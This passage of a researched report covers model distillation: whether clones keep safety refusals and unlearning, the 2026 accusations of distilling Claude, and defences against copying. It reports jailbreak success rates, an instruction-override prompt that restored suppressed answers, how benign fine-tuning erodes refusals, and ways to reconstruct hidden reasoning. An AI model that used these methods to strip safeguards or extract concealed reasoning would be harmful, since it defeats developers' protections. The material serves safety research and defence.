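2. Ask the model to state its system prompt in words.
3. Build up the answer one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that make the data most probable.

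SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number lists from models instructed to love an animal. Seven standard prompt-search methods never did. SALVE also worked on data that had failed to change a clone's behaviour. A positive result therefore shows that the data contains the information, but whether a clone will absorb it depends on the training.

If the clone already exists, its weights can reveal the trait. Amjith and colleagues found which words the changes in a clone's weights made more likely. From those words, they identified the trait of nearly every clone, including traits that never appeared in the clone's pictures.

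Most of these tests used traits that a word or a short instruction can describe. For the random-network task, Dubiński and colleagues tried several system prompts, including a description of the network and up to 128 worked examples, but none matched the clone. A search for an instruction that reveals a trait could easily miss a skill like this.

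## Do safety training and unlearning carry over to the clone?

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. A clone often refuses fewer of them than the model it started from, because the copier's prompts rarely call for a refusal and training on them weakens any tendency to refuse that the clone already had. Cloning can also improve safety, because a clone that starts from random weights may never acquire a dangerous ability that a developer trained the base network to hide.

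### Anthropic's claim

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that models built this way are "unlikely to retain" safeguards against uses such as developing bioweapons, but gives no measurements to support this. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) made the more easily checked claim that companies have released distilled models without safeguards to match their abilities.

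The February claim is partly true of any clone, because some of a commercial model's safeguards are separate systems that check requests and answers, and training on the model's answers doesn't copy those systems. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), about 10% of the R1 reasoning model's answers to safety tests were unsafe with the company's external risk controls, and more than 20% were unsafe without them.

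Tests of released models support the October claim. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) tested a model from Zhipu, which Anthropic says distilled the hacking skills of American models. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in tests. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, is one of the three companies Anthropic accused. In an earlier evaluation, NIST found that a version of R1 answered 94% of malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals), compared with 8% for American models.

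These figures show that the safeguards are weak, but not that distillation weakened them, because a company can neglect safety training whether or not it has copied another model. To test the February claim, researchers have to compare a clone with both its base network and the model it started from.

### Clones compared with their starting models

DeepSeek published both R1 and several clones of it, so the original can be compared with its copies. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) describes how their training differed. R1 had a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded safe answers, using 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. The clones only learned to predict about 800,000 samples of R1's writing, and DeepSeek documents no separate safety training for them.

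In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the 70-billion-parameter clone, which DeepSeek built from Meta's Llama 3.3. The table shows how often each model responded safely to harmful tasks.

| Test | Starting model (Llama 3.3) | Clone | Base network (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
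| Misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| Phishing conversations | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Distillation made the clone less safe than Llama, its starting model, on every test. The clone ended up about as safe as R1, the network it was trained to copy, averaging 28% to R1's 27%. Because R1's safeguards were so weak, this comparison can't show what happens when the copied network has strong ones.

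Distillation doesn't always make answers more harmful. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six R1 clones with their starting models. The clones identified risky content slightly less accurately (74.0%, compared with 76.2% for the starting models), but they gave harmful answers less often (3.1%, compared with 5.6%).

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, tested what happens when a copier collects only harmless answers. They sent medical questions to Meditron-7B and trained a Llama 3 model on 25,000 of its answers for about $12. On 50 hand-written harmful prompts, the clone gave unsafe answers 86% of the time, compared with 66% for Meditron and 46% for Llama before the training. But the test was small, and here too the original, Meditron, was already unsafe most of the time.

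### Why refusals disappear

If none of the copier's prompts makes the base network refuse, the training data contains no refusals, so the loss is the same whether the clone would refuse a harmful request or answer it.

Training on harmless prompts can also erode refusals that the clone already has. Suppose a model gives each request a refusal score of b + 5h, where h is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and b starts at −2. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts this score into the probability that the model refuses.

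| | b | Refuses harmless requests | Refuses harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2 | 12% | 95% |
| After training on harmless requests | −5 | 0.7% | 50% |

Training lowers b because every example pairs a harmless request with a helpful answer. It doesn't change the coefficient of 5 on h, because h is 0 in every example. The model still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests as well as before, but it now answers half of the harmful ones.

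Something similar happens in real models. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data to make 138 new versions. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. The researchers also trained probes on the original models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied the probes unchanged to the new versions.

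At the end of the user's request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, with an AUC of at least 0.9987. A few tokens later, at the last marker before the model starts its answer, the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weaker refusals, and to 87% in the others. The weakened models still contained the information that a request was harmful, but less of it reached the point where the answer begins. A developer could therefore catch harmful requests to such a model with a probe at the end of the request.

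How much refusals weakened depended heavily on the training data. General instructions from the Alpaca dataset weakened them in all 21 of the LoRA versions trained on it, across seven of the models, while maths problems did so in only one of those seven models. After 200 training steps on Alpaca, one Llama model provided a plan when asked how to rob a bank, but it still refused when trained for 200 steps on maths problems instead.

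### Distillation or ordinary fine-tuning?

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used base networks and clones that had all been through safety training. They distilled each clone on harmless instructions, using both the dataset's answers and the base network's soft labels. For comparison, they also trained models on the dataset's answers alone. The table shows how often each model complied with the harmful requests in two tests. The chat format includes the special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and the plain format omits them.

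| Model and test | Before training | Answers alone, chat format | Distilled, chat format | Distilled, plain format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% | 14.3% |
| Qwen 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
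| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% | 17.8% |

Distillation in the chat format made every clone less safe. But in half of the rows, training on the answers alone reduced safety at least as much, so fine-tuning in general probably causes much of the loss. Llama's HarmBench result is the clearest sign that distillation can reduce safety further.

The plain format did less damage, although the researchers tested all the models in the chat format. They think the format of the clone's input is the main cause, but their other results only partly support this. In tests on Llama and Gemma, compliance rose by at most 2.3 percentage points when either network alone received the chat format. The largest increases came when both networks received it, but Llama's compliance on HarmBench also rose by 17.6 points when neither did.

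### Copying refusals on purpose

A copier who wants a safe clone can send harmful prompts to the base network and train on the refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this with OpenAI's o1-mini in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They trained three chat models on o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages, then tested them on a separate set of prompts. Jailbreaks worked on o1-mini only 3.1% of the time, but the training did not make any of the clones safer overall. The success rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for a small Gemma model and from 5.7% to 8.3% for a Qwen model. A small increase for Llama was not statistically significant.

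The researchers attribute part of the problem to answers that discuss a sensitive topic cautiously without refusing outright, which made up about a third of o1-mini's answers. Clones may learn from them to discuss such topics without learning what o1-mini won't say. Removing these answers reduced the damage and in some cases reversed it, though the clones still got worse at maths.

Training on a base network's reasoning about safety has worked better. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) started with a 7-billion-parameter R1 clone that, under attack, answered 79.75% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Training the clone on safety reasoning from two much stronger models made it considerably safer than training it on its own. But *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that clones trained on safety reasoning still differed from their base networks in safety,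 and that larger or more capable base networks did not always produce safer clones.

R1's clones may also have picked up some of its refusal habits. Yamaguchi and colleagues asked two of them for help with identity theft and wrote the first sentence of their reasoning for them. Both clones usually refused when that sentence described someone asking how to commit the crime, but almost always complied when it was worded as "I'm trying to figure out" how someone might do it. The researchers suggest that the clones inherited this pattern from R1, but a model with no connection to R1 might react to the two sentences in the same way.

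### Unlearning can leave an ability in place

Unlearning is training meant to remove an ability or piece of knowledge from a model. Often it only suppresses the ability, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. Researchers test for this with a relearning attack, fine-tuning the model on examples of the ability and measuring how quickly it returns.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first asked whether perfect behaviour would be enough to pass this test. They trained a 100-million-parameter language model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, with Korean as the ability to remove. They also trained a model of the same design on the English text alone, which they call the oracle because it shows what perfect removal would look like. They then trained two networks to match the oracle's outputs on both languages:

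- the model that already knew Korean
- a network with random starting weights

Both ended up matching the oracle almost exactly. The researchers then fine-tuned all three networks on Korean for up to 500 steps, trying several learning rates and counting each network's fastest recovery. The network that had previously learned Korean relearned it quickly. The one with random starting weights took about as long as the oracle. An arithmetic experiment that tried to keep addition and subtraction but remove multiplication and division gave the same result.

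A network with two weights shows how such a difference can exist even when outputs are equal. Its output is m × k, where k is stored knowledge and m controls whether that knowledge reaches the output. An output of 5 means the ability is fully present. In the original network, m is 1 and k is 5. Unlearning lowers m to 0 without changing k. A clone trained from random starting weights also learns to set m to 0, but its k might be 0.1. The table shows one step of relearning, with a loss of ½(output − 5)² and a step size of 0.02.

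| | m | k | Output | m after one step | Output after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned network | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Clone from random weights | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The unlearned network recovers half of its ability in a single step because it only has to reconnect knowledge it still contains, while the clone contains almost none of that knowledge.

### Distilling an unlearned model

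A real developer has no oracle, since building one means finding every relevant document in the training data and then training a new model without them. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced the oracle with an unlearned model:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the original model. One of the three they tested, called MaxEnt, trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it sees forbidden text.
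2. Distil the unlearned model into a network of the same design with random starting weights, using soft labels on the original training text.
3. Run the relearning attack on both.

The developer doesn't need to remove the Korean text before step 2. The unlearned model's predictions on that text are nearly uniform, so they teach the clone very little Korean. Step 1 needs labels for less than 0.01% of the training data.

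The clones relearned the forbidden ability much more slowly than the unlearned models did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the forbidden data. The result depended on how well the initial unlearning had worked. In arithmetic, MaxEnt left the base network with 80% accuracy on the abilities to keep and 1.3% on those to remove. Another method, RMU, left it with 62% and 6.8%, and the resulting clone was less resistant to relearning.

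### Trading computation for robustness

Training a clone from random weights is expensive. Lee and colleagues' cheaper method, UNDO, damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation. The clone's starting weights are

(1 − α) × unlearned model's weights + α × β × random weights

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 2 and a random value of 0.5 combine to give 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.83. Setting α to 0 leaves the model unchanged, and setting both α and β to 1 makes the weights fully random. Training continues until the clone recovers at least 95% of the unlearned model's performance on the abilities it is meant to keep, or until it has gone through the original training data once.

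The researchers score robustness on a scale from 0, where the ability returns as easily as in the unlearned model, to 1, where it returns as slowly as in a model trained on filtered data. For example, if the unlearned model scores 80% on the forbidden task after a relearning attack and the model trained on filtered data scores 20%, a clone that scores 50% has a robustness of 0.5.

Raising α increased both robustness and the computation needed for repair. In the language experiment, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the computation spent, and an α of 0.2 already helped noticeably. Arithmetic required an α of at least 0.55. The noise scale β mattered much less, and shrinking the weights alone could also work. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the computation.

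Stanton and colleagues' clones, which started from a similar mixture, copied the base network well only if they started close to its weights. But in UNDO, a clone that starts too close keeps the abilities that the developer wanted to remove.

### A more realistic test

Lee and colleagues also applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B. They used the WMDP benchmark, which measures knowledge that could help someone build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. With α at 0.25, UNDO slowed relearning of both kinds of knowledge with both unlearning methods they tried.

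But the clone scored 4.88% lower on the general-knowledge test MMLU, and some other methods achieved a similar balance between robustness and general ability. The researchers suspect they trained the clone too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma was originally trained on. They expect developers with more data and computing power to do better, but the experiment doesn't show this.

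Related methods, though not replications, have had some success. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) used distillation to remove visual knowledge from a model that processes images and text. After the model was retrained on 20% of the forgotten data, its accuracy on questions about that data rose only from 29.3% to 30.6%.

*DUET* (2026) starts with a model that refuses to discuss a topic because of an instruction in its prompt and distils the refusals into a clone's weights. Telling the original model to ignore its earlier instructions restored many of its answers about Harry Potter, but had little effect on the clone. This is a much weaker test than relearning, because the attacker changes only the prompt.

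### Which hidden properties does a clone lose?

A refusal that the copier's prompts never trigger doesn't affect the outputs the clone learns from, and neither does an ability that the base network never shows. Whether the clone ends up with either one depends mostly on its starting weights.

| Clone starts from | An ability the base network hides | Refusals the prompts never trigger |
|---|---|---|
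| Random weights | Mostly absent, and slow to relearn | Absent |
| A pretrained model without safety training | Present if the starting model has it | Absent |
| A safety-trained chat model | Present if the starting model has it | The starting model's own refusals, often weakened |

Most people who distil a language model use a pretrained student, so they should not expect the benefit that Lee and colleagues found. Distilling an unlearned model into an ordinary Llama model would not remove the information about biological weapons already stored in Llama's weights. The closest comparison is the network that had once been trained on Korean, which relearned the language quickly even though it had learned to behave like the oracle.

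The copier may also want abilities that are both useful and dangerous. Fixing software, for example, takes much of the same skill as attacking it, and a model that is good at fixing software shows that skill when it answers harmless requests. A clone can therefore learn the skill from those answers without being trained on the refusals that limit its use.

Hidden properties can still carry over to a clone. As the previous section described, a clone that starts from the same pretrained model as its base network can acquire traits from unrelated data. Clones trained on soft labels also sometimes acquired triggered refusals that clones trained on written answers did not. UNDO uses soft labels and a clone that keeps part of the base network's weights, so a developer who relies on it needs to run the relearning test on the finished clone.

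## What is copied when a deployed language model is distilled without permission?

Someone who distils a company's chat model without permission copies some of its abilities into a different model. The result isn't a clone in the strict sense, because the company's interface reveals too little of the original. Early imitations picked up ChatGPT's style but little of its knowledge. Newer ones can learn much more, because they train on written-out reasoning. In 2026 American AI companies and US government agencies accused Chinese companies of unauthorized distillation on a huge scale, but nobody has published measurements of how much the accused companies' models gained from it.

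### What an outsider gets

A chat interface returns text. It seldom returns probabilities, and it doesn't return activations or weights. Researchers have worked out the last layer of some commercial models from their answers, as described earlier, but not the layers below it. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but most commercial ones show users only the answer and a short summary of those steps.

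A copier who can see only the base network's text output must train on its written answers (sequence-level distillation). The copier usually starts with another pretrained model, with its own design, vocabulary and knowledge. Training on the answers makes this model respond more like the base network to prompts similar to those the copier sent. Like others who steal networks, the copier usually wants accuracy more than fidelity.

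Researcher Nathan Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published on Interconnects, describes current practice as training on synthetic data, not as distillation in its original sense. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* adds that developers use strong models to compare answers and check solutions.

A copier who uses the base network as a grader may never train on text the base network wrote. Suppose the copier's model writes four solutions to a problem and the base network scores them 2, 9, 5 and 4. Training then makes the model more likely to write solutions like the second. The model learns to write solutions that the base network scores highly, but its wording may stay quite different from the base network's.

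### Style without knowledge

After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, many developers trained open models on its answers, and some claimed to have nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on about 50,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online and about 37,000 answers from other public sources.

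In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, human raters judged about 70% of the imitations' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

But on tests with right and wrong answers, covering general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the imitations did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. When the researchers asked one imitation to compare two machine-learning methods, its answer had the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list and a closing summary, but the content was wrong. Raters without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors.

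Imitating a single skill worked much better than imitating ChatGPT's general ability. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of one factual test, and a model trained on them scored close to ChatGPT on that test. Starting with a larger model improved general ability far more than adding ChatGPT data did. The researchers argue that a fine-tuning set perhaps a thousandth the size of the pretraining text can't supply the knowledge a weak model lacks.

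### Reasoning as training data

The answer to a maths problem may be one number, which contains almost no information about how to solve the next problem. A written solution can contain thousands of tokens, and learning to predict them trains a model on each step of the method.

DeepSeek showed how well this works in January 2025 by distilling its own R1 model. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's reasoning solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American maths competition, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek trained the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone. Unlike the models in the 2023 study, the Qwen model had probably already learned most of the mathematics it needed, but still had to learn how to apply it.

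American companies now hide most of their models' reasoning, partly to prevent such copying. Anthropic tested how much difference this makes. According to 许 (Xu Chao), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. A model trained on summarised reasoning scored 71.8%. Summarising lowered the copy's score by 8.6 percentage points. How much of the 71.8% came from Claude depends on what the model could do before this training.

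Hiding the reasoning may protect less than that result suggests. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, trained small models on reasoning reconstructed from the summaries and answers that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini reveals. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters then scored 52.4% on a maths test, compared with 16.4% when it trained on only the summaries and answers. Part of that gap may be because the weaker training data made the model worse. On the same test, training on answers alone lowered a Qwen model's score from 71.2% to 61.0%.

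A second comparison is more convincing. On a set of hard science and maths questions, a Qwen model scored 31.6% after training on the reconstructed reasoning and 19.7% after training on the reasoning of a weak open model.

The reconstructed text does not have to match what the base network wrote. In some tests, models learned better from it than from the real reasoning, perhaps because the real reasoning contains dead ends. A model trained this way can acquire an ability without copying the process the base network used.

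### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for about 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

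Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses and data attached to the requests, and that other companies confirmed some of the findings. It also says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them.

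| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and keeping exchanges for training. According to the report, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, so some people who thought they were using its Kimi model were reading Claude's answers. Some of the forwarded requests contained confidential company data.

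In a joint advisory the same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a broader accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China). The US agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

In talks with US officials in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments.

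Some of the evidence is independent of the accusers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found researchers openly describing the practice. In 2024, for example, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to build a training set of 10,750 examples for a Qwen model. The team also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

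### How much of the models' ability came from copying?

The accusers say copying matters a great deal, but they have not published an estimate of how much of the companies' progress comes from it. Anthropic wrote in February that this progress depends "in significant part" on American models. A US official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

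The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. These are good evidence that the companies valued the data, but they don't show how much the data improved their models. An exchange is also not the same as a training example, since most of Zhipu's traffic during one ten-day period went to cleaning up text it had already collected, and several companies used Claude to grade answers or write code.

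Even so, the campaigns were large enough to have had a substantial effect. Alibaba's reported total is nearly 190 times the roughly 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to train its clones of R1. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but those experiments don't measure the effect of distillation on any particular Chinese model.

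Parts of the agencies' account are also hard to interpret. Their list of models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both of those models came out after that period, and R1 was released in January 2025. The agencies may be referring to later updates of R1 and V3. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download. They also say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, whereas Anthropic says the campaigns it found targeted its Opus models.

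Companies also combine distillation with other resources. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the result depends partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much computing power they have for training. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) treats distillation as one of three ways to close the gap with American developers, along with obtaining more computing power and industrial espionage. Lambert points out that the source model may contribute to only one stage of a long training process, so its effect is hard to isolate.

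The most direct test would be to train the same model with and without the American data and compare the results. Only the accused companies have everything needed to do this for their own models. Until one of them publishes such a comparison, the evidence supports the claim that copying helped, but not that it was the main cause.

### Hiding the reasoning

Companies' main defence is to give copiers less useful text. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and Anthropic has restricted developers from changing the conversation that precedes that reasoning. The restriction first applied to new API accounts, then to all API accounts for Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic acknowledges that developers have legitimate reasons to change the conversation, and some have had to rewrite their software.

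OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes a similar combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. These results cover only the attacks OpenAI tried, and people outside the company may find others.

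O'Shei objects that customers pay for the hidden reasoning and need it to supervise agents. The reasoning isn't always a reliable account of what a model is doing, but it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. If an agent is about to delete the wrong files, its written plan may reveal the mistake in time to stop it, while a summary may leave that detail out.

Researchers disagree about how much protection a summary of the model's reasoning gives. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's tests on coding and defensive security, models trained on the exact reasoning did better than models trained on summaries, even after a little reinforcement learning. But *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences that seem to work right after distillation fail once the copier trains the model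 further. It also found that simple attacks using text easily obtained from current interfaces improved reasoning as much as attacks that extracted all the hidden text.

The two results may differ because the tasks or the amount of further training differed. A serious copier would probably do a lot of reinforcement learning, so a defence tested without that training may look stronger than it is. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that defences which examine many requests together could work better than those that protect each answer separately.

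### Detecting copiers

A single request from a copier can look ordinary, but the pattern is clearer when hundreds of accounts send thousands of similar prompts about the same narrow skill. Companies therefore look for coordinated accounts, and also use classifiers to detect attempts to extract a model's reasoning. Xu reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

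Anthropic puts its classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%, or fewer than 1,000 of every million honest requests. Since 24 September 2026, it has charged for blocked requests if the safeguard that blocked them has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. The charge makes repeated attacks more expensive, but honest customers also pay it when the classifier blocks them by mistake. Some customers may also have to prove their identity to keep their accounts.

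Blocking copiers also costs the company money, because they are paying customers. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away requests that would have involved trillions of tokens. A competitor that does less to stop copying can keep such revenue, and copiers can switch to its models.

### Altering the answers

The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive, to make them less useful for training. One technique, antidistillation sampling, changes how the base network chooses each token. The owner uses a stand-in for the copier's model to estimate how much each possible token would help it learn, then lowers the scores of the most helpful ones:

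new score = log p − λ × estimated help

Here p is the token's original probability, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose λ is 1 and there are two tokens. The first has a probability of 0.6 and an estimated help of 1, and the second has a probability of 0.4 and an estimated help of 0. After the scores are turned back into probabilities, the first token's probability falls from 0.6 to about 0.36.

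Altering answers to make them less useful for training often makes them less useful to the reader too, and existing defences of this kind have made the original model's answers noticeably worse. An owner can limit the damage by altering only the answers to suspicious accounts, but an honest customer wrongly suspected would then get worse answers without knowing it, whereas they would notice if their request were blocked.

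MISLEADER, a defence for classifiers, is meant to work without identifying copiers. It answers queries with a group of models distilled from the original. The owner trains these models to stay accurate on ordinary inputs while a simulated clone learns as little as possible from their answers. A chat model is harder to protect this way because its answers are long and users value the explanations as well as the conclusions.

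Owners can also watermark their text, which doesn't prevent copying but can sometimes help to prove it, as described earlier.

### What a 90% to 99% reduction means

In October 2026, Anthropic announced early evidence that its new methods had reduced the data copiers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the figure refers to reasoning tokens. It therefore doesn't measure how many final answers copiers still obtain or how much their models improve.

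The remaining data could also be enough to train a copy. If the reduction applied equally to exchanges, Alibaba's 151 million would fall to between 1.5 and 15 million, still more than the 800,000 samples used to train the R1 clones. Anthropic also can't count campaigns it hasn't detected, and the defences don't affect data that copiers collected earlier or can get from another company's model.

### Contracts and law

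Distillation itself is not illegal, as Reuters notes. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid training competing systems without permission. Breaking those terms is mainly a breach of contract. US officials have warned that some of the collection could also amount to intellectual-property theft, but that accusation is legally unsettled. Anthropic also alleges the use of stolen payment cards or access keys, which raises legal questions regardless of whether distillation is allowed.
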